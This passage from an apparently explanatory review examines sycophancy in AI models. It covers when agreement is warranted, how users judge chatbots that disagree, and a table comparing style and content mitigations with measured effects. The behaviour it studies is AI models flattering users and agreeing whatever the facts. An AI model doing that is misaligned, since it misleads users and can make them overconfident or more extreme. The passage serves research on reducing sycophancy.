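Agreement is the right reply when the facts support the user. If the man's brother had asked him to tell the whole family, "You're not in the wrong" might be correct, and searching for objections would only make the man feel guilty for no reason. Developers can test whether an assistant's agreement depends on the facts by changing one important fact and checking whether the verdict changes.

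Balance may still have uses beyond accuracy. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* describes experiments in which such chatbots gained the trust of people who believed conspiracy theories. That trust could help if it made those people more willing to consider good evidence about climate change, but the balance could do harm if they concluded from it that scientists were evenly divided. The second experiment had only 58 participants, 23 of whom held strong conspiracy beliefs about the climate, so its evidence is tentative.

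### Challenge that looks like bias

An assistant that disagrees with users may also lose influence because they decide it is biased. Participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* judged the disagreeable chatbots to be biased. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) carries a University of Michigan report that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues. Someone who thinks an assistant is promoting a political position has a reason to ignore even its good arguments.

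Disagreement doesn't always have this effect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, people who picked the challenging assistant were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say it gave the most objective advice. They may have been unusually receptive because they had chosen it themselves, but users may also be less suspicious of disagreement about personal problems than about politics. A user who seems to be the injured party in his own story might expect a sensible adviser to ask about the other side.

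Chatbots that disagreed with users also made their political views less extreme and less certain, even though the chatbots seemed biased. Perceived bias therefore reduces a chatbot's appeal more reliably than its influence. An assistant might cause less resentment by asking questions or describing the sister-in-law's position than by telling the user they are wrong, since it can do either without taking the opposite side.

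### Style and content compared

Changing an assistant's style can also make it less appealing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. A plainer assistant might therefore earn less trust, which would help users when it is wrong but hurt them when it is right.

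The final table lists style-level and content-level mitigations separately, although developers may find them harder to separate in training. The central-route column applies if users weigh the arguments, and the peripheral-route column applies if they follow cues. "None found" marks the empty cells. The results for withholding the verdict come from the neutral assistant, which also presented several perspectives. The results for contrary facts come from chats that also differed in flattery and agreement.

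| Mitigation | What it changes | Central route predicts | Peripheral route predicts | Measured effect on appeal | Measured effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: neutral tone | Warmth and informality | Little change | Less influence | Little change in quarrels (Cheng and colleagues); less trust in less conversational chatbots (McVerry) | None detected in quarrels (Cheng and colleagues) |
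| Style: no compliments | Praise | Little change, unless praise makes users trust their own thoughts more | Less influence | Agreement seemed more authentic (Sun and Wang) | None found with a clear difference in praise |
| Style: warning label | What users know about the assistant | Less weight on the verdict, but not on the reasons | Less influence if the source seems less impartial | Slightly lower trust and willingness to return | No significant benefit |
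| Content: withhold the verdict | Verdict | Little change if the reasons stay one-sided | Less influence | Less helpful and less understanding (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No difference in certainty or blame; weaker intentions to follow advice (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Content: add the strongest contrary facts | Balance of evidence | Less certainty | Little change if the verdict stays the same | Slightly higher for less one-sided chats (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Less one-sided chats did not make opposing sides surer of their directions (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
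| Content: include the other person's perspective | Whose experience the reply covers | More willingness to make amends | Little change if the verdict stays the same | None found | None found |
| Content: ask questions before judging | What the user and assistant consider first | Depends on the user's answers | No verdict to follow until later | None found | None found |
| Content: disagree openly | Verdict and reasons | Less certainty if the reasons are strong | Less certainty, or rejection of a source that seems biased | Lower respect, satisfaction and trust (Naveed and Fain); less enjoyment (Lee) | Users felt less in the right (Cheng and colleagues); less extreme and less certain (Rathje and colleagues); opinions changed about as often (Naveed and Fain) |
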